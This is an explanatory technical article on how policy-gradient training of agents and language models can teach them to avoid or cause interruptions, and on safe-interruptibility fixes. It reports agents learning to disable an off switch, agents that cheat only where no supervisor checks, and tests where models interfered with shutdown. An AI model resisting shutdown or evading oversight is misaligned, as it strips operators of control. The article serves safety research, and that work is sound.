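# Removing interruption incentives from policy-gradient training

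## Interrupted episodes and what policy-gradient training learns from them

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and reward. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number as reward, and repeats this until the run stops. Each run is an episode, and the rule the agent uses to pick actions is its policy. In a language model, the network is the policy. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an episode is usually a whole response.

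Sometimes a person or a safety device stops an episode before it finishes. Someone might press the stop button when a warehouse robot heads for a worker, or a user might interrupt a coding agent that has started deleting the wrong files. The interruption changes how much reward the episode collects, and the training method learns only from reward. Training can therefore teach the agent to prevent interruptions or, under some reward schemes, to cause them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) calls for agents that do neither, a property known as safe interruptibility. Whether an agent can have this property depends a good deal on how it learns, and policy gradients, the family of methods now common for training language models to reason, are among the harder cases.

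### Returns, baselines and advantages

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to 1, makes later rewards count for less. A language model in training on mathematics often gets a single reward at the end, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without discounting, its return is then that one number at every step.

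A policy-gradient method raises the probability of actions that led to better returns than expected. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the direction of the update as

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ are the parameters of the policy $\pi$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the parameter change that makes action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The weight in front of it, $A$, is the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. It is defined as $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ there and then follows its policy. The update makes an action more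 likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Training has to estimate the advantage because its true value is unknown. A simple estimate takes the return the agent actually got and subtracts a baseline, the return expected in that situation. Schulman and colleagues prove that this subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged, provided the baseline does not depend on the action being judged. The subtraction only makes the estimate less noisy, so if an interruption has distorted the return, a better baseline of this kind does not remove the distortion.

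Many methods get their baseline from a critic, a learned estimate of $V(s)$ that trains alongside the policy. The critic's estimate can also replace rewards that have not arrived yet. After one step with reward $r_t$, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ estimates the advantage of the action, even if the episode has not ended. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, usually uses a weighted sum of such one-step estimates. These estimates are biased wherever the critic is wrong, and Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise because more data does not remove it.

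### GRPO, a policy gradient without a critic

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does away with the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, gives two reasons. The critic is typically a model about as large as the policy, with the memory bill to match, and a reward that arrives only on the last token makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question instead (64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*) and compares them with one another. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

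$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The group mean is the baseline, and dividing by the group's standard deviation sets the scale. The token index $t$ appears only on the left side of the equation, so every token of a response receives the same advantage. (*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step, where this does not hold.) If something cuts off a promising response and the scorer gives it 0, every token in it is penalized equally, including those in the sound reasoning.

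*Group Policy Gradient* (2025) compares PPO and GRPO and shows the difference that matters for interruptions. PPO's advantage includes $V(s_{t+1})$, an estimate of the reward still to come from a state in the middle of an episode, while GRPO's uses only final scores.

### Three reasons for an episode to stop

An episode terminates when the task is over and no further reward is possible, for example because a robot has reached its goal or fallen down, or a model has given its answer. An episode is truncated when it is cut off but could have continued, for example by a time limit that a programmer set to keep training runs short. *Handling Time Limits*, a documentation page for the Gymnasium library of training environments, distinguishes the two by whether the stopping condition is part of the task's definition. Earlier versions of the library reported both with a single "done" signal, and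 learning code that relied on it treated a robot that ran out of time like a robot that had fallen over.

The same time limit can be part of the task or only a convenience of training. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper to get as far as possible within a fixed time and let it see how much time remained. It learned to throw itself forward at the very end, a "photo finish". That is the right policy if the limit is part of the task, but the wrong one if the hopper is meant to keep hopping, because it ends in a fall.

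From here on, an interruption means an outside intervention that ends an episode or forces the agent's actions for a time. When it ends the episode, the record stops and no more rewards arrive, much as in truncation. When it forces the agent's actions, the record and the rewards continue, but the agent's own policy did not choose those actions. Orseau and Armstrong's theoretical paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) models interruption in the second way, with a separate "interruption policy" that takes over, for example to step the agent back from a cliff or hold it still.

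For language models, the best-studied kind of interruption is a length limit. Training code cuts off any response that exceeds a fixed number of tokens. *PAEC* (2026), a study of training on reasoning problems, set the limit at 3,072 tokens in its main experiments, and about a tenth of responses hit it early in training. A response cut off before its final answer usually scores as wrong, even if its reasoning would have led to the right answer.

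A length limit is partly like an operator's stop, since both cut off an episode that could have continued and leave an incomplete solution to score. But a length limit falls at the same token count for every response, and an agent avoids it by finishing sooner, which developers often want anyway. An operator reacts to what the agent is doing. The dig.watch article *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that Anthropic analysed millions of interactions and found that experienced users of its coding agent interrupt it more often during complex tasks. When stops depend on the work in this way, an agent can lower its chance of being stopped by choosing different work or by making its work harder to see, and neither has a counterpart under a length limit. The operator may also have been right to stop the agent, and a stop that prevents damage is evidence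 about the agent's behaviour, whereas running out of tokens mostly isn't.

Research on user interruptions concerns trained models in use. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) interrupts a model's reasoning partway, and *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) gives web-browsing agents new instructions in the middle of a task. Both measure how well the models cope. Evidence about how policy-gradient training on such episodes would affect a model comes instead mostly from length limits and small simulated worlds.

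### Where the incentive comes from

Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so the robot gets a reward of 1 per box for carrying and 0.6 for sorting. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it back inside, which gives it a reward of 0. The robot now has more reason to stay inside and sort, because the human's interventions have made outdoor work less rewarding on average. It learns this without resisting anyone.

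A short calculation shows the general pattern. Let $p$ be the chance that an episode runs without interruption, and $m$ the mean reward of the episodes that do. Suppose interrupted episodes score 0. The average score that training tries to raise is then

$$J = p\,m + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p\,m,$$

and by the product rule its gradient is

$$\nabla J = p\,\nabla m + m\,\nabla p.$$

The term $p\,\nabla m$ improves the work that the agent does when it isn't interrupted. When $m$ is positive, the term $m\,\nabla p$ trains the agent to avoid interruption by any means available to the policy. The weight on this second term grows with the agent's skill, because a more skilled agent loses more reward when it is interrupted. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same decomposition for responses cut off by a length limit, in connection with an experiment on leaving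 such responses out of the update.

Training with a length limit seems to show an effect like that of $m\,\nabla p$. In *PAEC*, the share of cut-off responses started at a tenth, dropped quickly as the policy adapted to the budget, and stayed low. The term predicts this curve, but a model that had only become quicker at solving the problems would produce it too.

Still, $m\,\nabla p$ is one of two terms, and the other can outweigh it. *Cliff* (2026), a paper on crediting the steps of a model's reasoning, derives the direction in which GRPO pushes response length. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the net push is towards longer responses if the correct ones are longer on average than the incorrect ones, and towards shorter responses if they are shorter. Cut-off responses are by construction the longest in their group, so scoring them as wrong raises the incorrect average and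 pushes towards shorter responses. The net push can still be towards longer responses if correct answers need long reasoning. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with a simpler method, fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, and finds that the GRPO-trained models wrote longer responses. Depending on the random seed, between 1.3 and 10.3 per cent of their test responses hit a cap of 4,352 tokens and were scored as wrong, against at most 3.3 per cent for the simpler method. These figures compare trained models at test time, so they do not measure the gradient directly, but they are evidence against any claim that a penalty on cut-off responses must leave a model with fewer of them.

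The sign of the incentive depends on the rewards. Real episodes seldom score exactly 0 when someone stops them, because the agent keeps what it has collected so far. Write $u$ for the mean score of interrupted episodes. Then $J = p\,m + (1-p)\,u$, and

$$\nabla J = p\,\nabla m + (1-p)\,\nabla u + (m-u)\,\nabla p.$$

The sign of $m - u$ determines whether training favours avoiding interruption or causing it. Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 for each step until it finds the exit, and an undisturbed run takes 20 steps. If somebody removes the agent after 5 steps, it scores −5 instead of −20. Then $m - u = -20 - (-5) = -15$, so the term has changed sign and training favours whatever gets the agent stopped early. Leike and colleagues note more generally that if shutdown means a return of 0, an agent whose expected future reward is not exactly zero has something to gain from either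 preventing the shutdown or causing it.

Setting $u$ equal to $m$ would make the factor zero. An older proposal, called utility indifference, is similar. *Human Control* (2023) describes it as giving the agent a compensatory reward on shutdown, tuned so that the agent has no incentive to seek or avoid shutdown. Tuning the reward is the hard part, because the right amount depends on how the episode would have gone without the shutdown.

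The form of the interruption matters as much as the reward. In the off-switch environment of Leike and colleagues, a grid of at most ten by ten cells, each step also gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 50. The direct path crosses a tile where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends at 100 steps. The agent keeps losing 1 per step while it is held, so an interrupted episode scores −100, and the agent has an incentive to avoid the interruption. If the interruption ended the episode immediately, the agent would lose only the few points from the steps it had already taken. That would still be worse than reaching the goal, but by a far smaller margin. If the goal also gave no reward, the agent would do best to get itself interrupted.

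The environment also contains a button, off the direct path, that disables the interruption. Leike and colleagues trained two agents in this environment. A2C, a policy-gradient method with a critic, learned to detour to the button and press it. Rainbow, which learns the values of actions and belongs to the Q-learning family, ignored the interruptions, but only after a small change that made it learn from the action executed instead of the one it had proposed. The experiment dates from 2017 and is small (networks with two layers of 100 units, a million steps, the worst quarter of the runs dropped), but it is a direct observation of a policy-gradient agent learning to disable its off switch solely for reward.

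Language models have since shown behaviour that looks similar. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reviews this work, including tests in which some frontier models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. Such tests measure the trained model's behaviour without tracing it to interrupted episodes in training, so they are poor evidence for or against the mechanism above.

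### The button example

A smaller hypothetical case makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Its numbers were chosen for convenience and do not come from an experiment.

An agent chooses between two plans. "Work" earns 1, but an operator interrupts it half the time, and an interrupted episode scores 0. "Disable the button first" takes a little effort, so it earns 0.9, but nobody can interrupt it.

| Plan | Reward if uninterrupted | Chance of interruption | Average score |
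|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disable the button first | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Let $q$ be the probability that the policy chooses "work". Then

$$J(q) = 0.5\,q + 0.9\,(1-q) = 0.9 - 0.4\,q, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dq} = -0.40.$$

The derivative is negative at every value of $q$, so training moves all the way towards disabling the button. Without interruptions, "work" would be worth 1 and the derivative would be $+0.10$, so the operator's stops reverse the direction of training. Disabling the button lowers the reward by 0.1, so any interruption rate above one in ten is enough to cause this reversal.

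The decomposition into $p$ and $m$ shows that the reversal comes from the change in how often episodes escape interruption. At $q = 0.5$, three quarters of all episodes escape ($p = 0.75$), and their mean reward $m$ is about 0.93. The term $p\,dm/dq$, which measures the effect of the change in mean reward among these episodes, is about $+0.07$ and favours "work". The term $m\,dp/dq$, which measures the effect of the change in the share of episodes that escape, is about $-0.47$. The two terms add up to the total of $-0.40$.

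GRPO produces the same result from samples. Suppose a group of eight responses at $q = 0.5$ contains each outcome at its expected frequency: two episodes of uninterrupted work scoring 1, two of interrupted work scoring 0, and four of disabling scoring 0.9. The group mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.41. Uninterrupted work gets an advantage of about $+0.74$, disabling about $+0.49$, and interrupted work about $-1.72$. Although uninterrupted work gets the highest advantage, the average over the four "work" episodes is about $-0.49$, so the policy shifts towards disabling. The agent did nothing differently in the two "work" episodes that scored 0; they scored lower only because the operator interrupted them.

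### Four answers

There are four main ways to score an episode that an interruption has cut into.

- Training can count the interruption as an ordinary outcome and score what the agent actually collected, as Pardo and colleagues advise for a time limit that belongs to the task.
- It can bootstrap, which means putting a critic's estimate in place of the rewards that nobody observed, as they advise when the limit is only a device of training.
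- It can mask, leaving the interrupted steps or the whole episode out of the policy update, as He and colleagues tried with cut-off responses.
- Or it can substitute a counterfactual return, an estimate of what the agent would have earned without the interruption, which Riedl and Harrison's *Enter the Matrix* (2017) obtains by letting the interrupted agent carry on in a simulation.

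## How safe-interruptibility theory changes the learning target

The warehouse robot stays indoors because its learning algorithm treats the operator's stops as part of the task, which lowers the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting. Orseau and Armstrong want a learner that learns to prefer going out even though operators stop it throughout training. They assume the reward is correct, so only the stops lead the robot to the wrong behavior.

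Their solution changes both how an interruption enters the training data and what the agent learns from those data.

### Interruption as a forced action

In the warehouse story, the shutdown acts like a feature of the environment. From the data alone, a learner can't tell it apart from a door that jams half the time. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the interruption take over the agent's choice of action and leave the environment alone. In the record it then looks as if the agent had decided to turn back. (Utility indifference, with its compensatory rewards, leaves the actions alone.)

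An interruption scheme consists of an initiation function $I$, an interruption policy $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ and a bound $\theta_t$. The function $I(s)$ gives a number from 0 to 1 for whether the situation calls for an interruption, for example because the robot is at the edge of a cliff or an operator has sent a signal. The interruption policy determines what the agent does then. The bound $\theta_t$, also between 0 and 1, limits how often the takeover happens at step $t$. Together they turn a base policy $\pi$ into the policy that the agent actually follows:

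$$\mathrm{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

$\theta_t$ is the probability that pressing the button takes effect, not the probability that somebody presses it. If $I(s) = 1$ and $\theta_t = 0.9$, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability 0.9 and its own policy otherwise.

A base policy is safely interruptible if it ends up behaving as well as the best policy would in a world where nobody interrupts again. To put this in symbols, let $h_t$ be the history up to step $t$, produced by the interrupted agent. Let $V^{\pi}(h_t)$ be the return to be expected if the agent follows $\pi$ from there without further interruption, and $V^{*}(h_t)$ the same for the best possible policy. Safe interruptibility requires

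$$\lim_{t \to \infty}\big[V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t)\big] = 0$$

with probability 1. This has to hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy, with some sequence of bounds $\theta_t$ that rises to 1. A weaker version only asks that the gap vanish on average over time.

The definition is about the long run, so it sets no limit on how long the bias may last. An agent can also satisfy the definition while earning very little reward, since operators may keep interrupting it all the time.

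### Why maximizing the interrupted return fails

An agent could look for the base policy that collects the most reward with the interruptions included. Orseau and Armstrong call this the int-optimal policy and show with a two-state example that it is not safely interruptible.

The agent starts in state $s_1$, and the discount factor is 0.5. In $s_1$, action $b$ earns a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action $a$ earns 1 and takes it to $s_2$. In $s_2$, action $a$ earns 1 again, but an interruption can force the agent to take $b$, which earns 0.

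Without interruptions, always taking $a$ is worth $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$, and always taking $b$ is worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. The best policy is therefore $a$. Now suppose that $\theta = 0.5$. The agent that always tries to take $a$ gets 1 on its first step and an average of 0.5 on its second. Even if it got the full reward of 1 on every step after that, its return would be only

$$1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{1 - 0.5} = 1.75.$$

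Later interruptions push the true value lower still, and this upper bound falls to 1.5 as $\theta$ rises to 1. The agent that always takes $b$ never enters $s_2$, so nobody interrupts it and its value stays at 1.8. The int-optimal policy is therefore to stay in $s_1$. Without interruptions, that policy's value is 0.2 below the best policy's, and more training does not narrow the gap. As in the button example, the agent avoids interruption, but here it does so by staying out of $s_2$.

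### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, which estimates the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves one entry part of the way, by a learning rate $\alpha$, towards a target:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\big].$$

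Suppose the agent takes $a$ in $s_1$, receives 1 and arrives in $s_2$, where an interruption forces $b$. Q-learning first updates the entry for $a$ in $s_1$. The target is the reward of 1 plus half the highest entry in $s_2$, which after enough training is the entry for $a$. This target doesn't depend on which action the agent takes in $s_2$. Q-learning then updates the entry for $b$ in $s_2$ with a reward of 0, which is accurate because $b$ does earn 0 there.

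In the long run, the entry for $a$ in $s_2$ reaches 2, the entry for $a$ in $s_1$ reaches $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$, and the entry for $b$ in $s_1$ reaches $0.9 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.9$. The agent prefers $a$, as it would without interruptions.

Sarsa's target, $r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$, uses the action that the agent actually took next instead of the best next action. With $\theta = 0.5$, the next action in $s_2$ is a forced $b$ at least half the time, and its low value passes into the entry for $a$ in $s_1$. That entry settles below 1.75 while the entry for $b$ settles at 1.8, so Sarsa learns to stay in $s_1$. Sarsa is on-policy because it learns the value of the behaviour it follows, which here includes the interruptions. Q-learning is off-policy because it can learn about the best policy while following another.

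Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by changing where the next action in the target comes from. Their Safe Sarsa uses

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big[r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a')\big], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_{t+1}).$$

The algorithm draws $a'$ from the base policy only for this calculation, and the agent may then take a different, forced action. On average, the update therefore matches that of ordinary Sarsa without interruptions, so the values the algorithm converges to no longer depend on $\theta$.

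Both algorithms need the interruption to be a forced action. Q-learning would not help the warehouse robot as first described, where the environment causes the shutdown. Its target takes the maximum over the agent's actions but still averages over the environment's responses, so going outside would still be valued at 0.5, against 0.6 for the alternative.

### The conditions

The theorems for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, and a finite environment in which the agent can reach every state from every other. The base policy must explore less and less, so that in the limit it takes the action with the highest Q-value. But the interrupted agent must try every action in every state infinitely often.

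This last requirement is why $\theta_t$ has to stay below 1. If interruptions always forced $b$ in $s_2$, the agent would never try $a$ there, and the entry for $a$ would keep its initial value. Orseau and Armstrong prove that $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$ rises slowly enough, for any constant $c'$ above 0 and up to 1, if the rate of random exploration falls as $c/\log t$. With $c' = 1$, the agent would still disregard about 7 per cent of interruptions after a million steps and about 5 per cent after a billion. Setting $c'$ to 0.1 brings the first figure below 1 per cent. Each step also brings a new draw, so an operator who keeps pressing will soon succeed in interrupting the agent. Even so, it is strange to ask a safety engineer to accept an emergency stop that is designed to fail occasionally, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether $\theta_t$ could rise faster.

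A fixed length limit on a language model's responses violates the exploration condition outright, because training never produces data on what the model would have written past the limit. An operator who lets some risky episodes run does leave data on what happens without an interruption.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker, on-average property for an idealized, uncomputable agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment. They offer this agent as a counterexample to the view that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down.

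### What the experiments add

In the off-switch task that Leike and colleagues built, an agent can reach the goal directly in 8 steps or take a 12-step route over a button that disables the switch. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, gives scores of 42 for the direct route and 38 for the button route in episodes without an interruption. With interrupted episodes scored at −100, the direct route averages −29 and the button route 38, so a reward maximizer gains 67 points by disabling the switch. Leike and colleagues' safety measure counts only uninterrupted episodes, so pressing the button lowers the score on that measure by 4 points.

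The theory predicts that A2C, which is on-policy, would press the button and that Rainbow, which is off-policy, would not. It also explains why Rainbow needed a change to its code. When the interruption held the agent in place, the environment replaced the agent's proposed move, "left", with "up". If Rainbow had recorded the result as the outcome of "left", it would have learned that walking left from that tile often fails, treating the interruption as part of the environment.

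Leike and colleagues also turned off Rainbow's usual multi-step returns, which add up the rewards from several actual steps before using an estimate for the rest. Because those steps include the actions the agent actually took, they make the algorithm partly on-policy. This effect appeared in another of their tasks, where an agent can drink whisky on its way to a reward and then moves mostly at random. With three-step returns, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky. That is the better outcome in this task, but an algorithm that takes account of its own random moves will also take account of an operator's interventions.

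A2C and Rainbow differ in far more than their policy type, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) compared simpler algorithms in a more general model, where the executed action can depend on the agent's policy in any way. This covers changes made by operators, safety filters and faulty motors. They tested two versions of Sarsa: Empirical Sarsa, which uses the executed next action in its target, and Virtual Sarsa, which draws the next action from the agent's policy, as Safe Sarsa does. They also trained an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that collect the most reward.

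| Algorithm | What it learns towards | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best next action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Next action drawn from the policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Next action executed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Total reward collected | Yes | No |

The final policies were consistent across training runs, although Virtual Sarsa alternated between strategies in some runs, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. No algorithm did well on both tasks. To get the desired behaviour on each task, a designer has to decide which disturbances the agent should learn about, record those as part of the environment, and record the others as changes to the agent's actions.

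Langlois and Everitt conclude that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not predict how it responds to modified actions, since Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but responds as Q-learning does. This conclusion depends partly on terminology. They call Virtual Sarsa on-policy because it draws its next action from the agent's current policy. But once an operator intervenes, that policy no longer produces the behaviour in the data, so by the stricter usage Virtual Sarsa is learning off-policy. Their own criterion avoids this ambiguity by checking whether the modified actions appear in the objective the algorithm satisfies in the limit.

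Langlois and Everitt also found that the two kinds of algorithm that disable the switch behave differently in a second environment, where an agent can do a task in reality or in a simulation and can cheat for extra reward in either. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation and aborts the real task if the policy cheats there. Empirical Sarsa moved to the simulation, where nobody was checking, and cheated. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and cheat in reality, which earns the most reward. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa cheated in both places, and the supervisor caught them every time. Langlois and Everitt argue that this may be the best result of the four, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

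Language models have only recently been tested on the off-switch task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four models on a text version without training them on it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about 41 on the safety measure, close to the maximum, but only because it misread the grid. It mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect, walked onto it, and concluded after being shut down that the object "must have been picked up." The GRPO experiments used four other tasks, so they don't show whether GRPO would teach a model to press the button. In one of those tasks, most of the GRPO-trained models learned to walk into water, which ends the episode. Çağatan and Zhao think the models mistook water for the goal, and GRPO reinforced the mistake because failing quickly incurs fewer step penalties than wandering for a long time. Drowning is part of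 that task, so it is a termination rather than an interruption, but the incentive to stop early is the same as in the maze example.

### What a policy-gradient version must replace

A policy-gradient method that trains on interrupted episodes without any correction follows, on average, the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{INT}^\theta(\pi)}\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The subscript means that the interrupted agent, and not the base policy, produced the episodes. This affects every part of the expression.

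The return $G_t$ extends Sarsa's target to the end of the episode. In Sarsa, a forced action enters the target through one term, which Safe Sarsa replaces. A return has no such term, because every reward after a forced action depends on where that action took the agent. A critic does not solve the problem by itself. If it learns $V(s)$ from the returns the agent received, it learns the value of being in $s$ when the operator may interrupt. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa can look up the value of an action the agent did not take because their table has an entry for it, whereas $V(s)$ holds only one number per state.

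The factor $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is correct only if the policy chose $a_t$. If an operator forces the robot to step back from a cliff and the episode then goes well, the update makes stepping back more likely, as if the policy had chosen it. The effect can be large, because $\nabla \log \pi$ equals $\nabla \pi / \pi$, and an operator tends to force actions that the policy gave a low probability. Q-learning can safely use the same step, because it learns from the result of stepping back, regardless of who chose the action.

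If the forced steps are labelled, training code can drop them from the update. As long as the interruption scheme doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, the remaining terms add up to the exact gradient of the average interrupted return. But the int-optimal policy maximizes that return, so in the two-state example an agent trained this way would still learn to stay in $s_1$. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that deleting whole interrupted histories isn't a safe alternative either.

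There is little evidence about the uncorrected update. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, on a one-step problem with three actions and rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where the environment favours whichever actions the policy makes unlikely. REINFORCE split its probability almost evenly between the first two actions and averaged −0.54. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa averaged −0.46, and the evolution strategy averaged 0.55. REINFORCE neither ignored the modification, as Q-learning did, nor adapted to it successfully. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work, and their problem is very different from one in which an operator can press a stop button.

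The data also contains only the states that the interrupted agent reached. For a Q-table this mostly affects the speed of learning, because each entry is stored separately and will converge to the correct value as long as visits continue. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so the most frequently visited states have the most influence on what it learns. With $\theta$ close to 1, the base policy rarely acts in the states where operators interrupt. If the interruption ends the episode, as it usually would for a language model, the states that would have followed are missing from the data.

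The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa show that each round of updates shrinks the error in a table of action values, but a method that adjusts the policy directly has no such table. Leike and colleagues write that policy gradients are not safely interruptible, but that a simple modification can sometimes make on-policy algorithms safely interruptible. They cite Orseau and Armstrong, who proved this only for Sarsa and said it was unclear whether policy-search methods could easily be repaired.

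## The case for counting an interruption as an ordinary outcome

The simplest way to handle an interrupted episode is to leave its return unadjusted and train on it like any other. Safe interruptibility rules this out because it requires the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again. Many agents will never work in a world without interruptions. In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state example, staying in $s_1$ is the better policy while interruptions continue. If they continue after training, an agent that had learned to disregard them would do worse in deployment.

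The usual interruption for a language model is a length limit. If a model will serve users under a cap of 8,000 tokens, a correct solution that it would have finished at token 9,000 is useless to them, so a score of 0 is accurate. This scoring also requires no critic, no simulator and no decision about which episodes to exclude.

### When the limit belongs to the task

Pardo and colleagues work out what such an agent has to know. If the task lasts exactly $T$ steps, the return from step $t$, written $G_{t:T}$, counts rewards only up to step $T$. The value of a state then depends on the time left as well as on the state itself:

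$$v_\pi(s, T-t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[G_{t:T} \mid S_t = s\big].$$

The agent must therefore receive the remaining time $T-t$ as an input. Without it, situations with different values look identical to the agent, a problem known as state aliasing.

Their smallest example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or jump to the second, for a reward of 1. It can't leave the second state, where it gets a reward of $-1$ per step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, for a total of 1. An agent that can't see the time can only jump with some fixed probability $q$ per step. With a time limit of $T = 2$ steps, jumping at once earns $1 - 1 = 0$ and waiting one step before jumping earns 1. The average total is therefore $q(1-q)$, which peaks at only 0.25 when $q = 0.5$. With a longer limit, the agent's best policy is never to jump.

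A second experiment shows how aliasing affects learned values. Pardo and colleagues trained two Q-learning agents in a grid with one goal worth a reward of 50 and another worth 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying put gives 0, and the episode ends after 3 steps. The agent that received the remaining time as an input went to the nearest goal when it could get there and otherwise stayed put. The other agent always headed for the nearest goal, even with too little time to reach it.

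Their formula for the second agent's values explains why. A cell two moves from the larger goal is worth about 47.5 with two or three steps left. With one step left it is worth 0, because the best the agent can do is avoid the penalty for moving. The agent without a clock learns a single value of about 31 for all three cases. That is well above 0, so it moves even on the last step, when it incurs the penalty but cannot reach the goal.

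Part of this error comes from Q-learning's use of its own estimates. A policy-gradient method that uses complete returns, such as REINFORCE, does not pass value on to cells from which the goal can't be reached, but it still can't solve the jumping problem without a clock.

Pardo and colleagues also tested PPO on a task where a car is stuck in a slow queue nine slots from its exit. Waiting moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80 per cent of the time but causes a crash, which ends the episode, 10 per cent of the time. With plenty of time, waiting is better because it never causes a crash. With one slot to go and one step left, overtaking is better because it reaches the exit 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for waiting. PPO with a clock learned to switch from waiting to overtaking as time ran down. Without a clock, it settled on fixed mixtures of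 the two actions that varied with the random seed.

Leaving out the clock also makes the critic less accurate. On a pendulum-balancing task with a limit of 1,000 steps, the critic with a clock learned that the expected return falls as the end approaches, while the standard critic slowly learned a constant average.

A language model is better placed than the car because its input contains everything it has written so far. Pardo and colleagues point out that if the limit never varies, an agent only needs to know the elapsed time, which it can measure itself. Under a fixed cap, then, the model has, in principle, the information it needs. If developers vary the cap between requests, they have to tell the model what it is.

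### Why leaving episodes out exerts no pressure

The main alternative for language models is masking, which leaves interrupted rollouts (sampled episodes) out of training. *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, by the practitioner kalomaze, objects that masking makes training differ from use, since nobody filters out overlong responses when a model is deployed. It argues that skipping these responses in training puts no pressure on the policy to avoid them.

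The decomposition $\nabla J = p\,\nabla m + m\,\nabla p$ supports this. Leaving cut-off responses out of training removes $m\,\nabla p$, the only term that responds directly to changes in how often responses finish. Responses may still get shorter if shorter answers happen to be better, but this is not guaranteed.

Experiments offer some support. He, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared masking with a penalty on long responses in *VL Norm*, a paper on how to weight responses of different lengths. Masking produced the longest responses, which they attribute to the missing penalty, and the length penalty produced the shortest. Neither method worked well in their tests. The developers of Skywork Open Reasoner 1 also tried masking and decided against it.

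The example kalomaze offers as a warning is weaker. Open-R1, a Hugging Face project, trained with GRPO and masking, and its rewards rose while its scores on separate tests fell. Harder problems tend to need longer reasoning, so masking long responses removes much of what a model could learn from those problems. But kalomaze concedes that the example has too many confounding variables to prove that masking caused the decline. The project attributed the collapse to batch size, since raising it from 32 prompts to 128 seemed to stop the collapse.

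kalomaze would accept either of two replacements for the mask: keep the cut-off responses and score them as failures, or change the reward so that long responses score less.

### How readily models adapt to a cut-off

Scoring cut-off responses as failures quickly makes them less common. In *PAEC*, their share soon fell from about a tenth to a low level. The paper describes the limit as a possible "implicit selection pressure" against very long responses.

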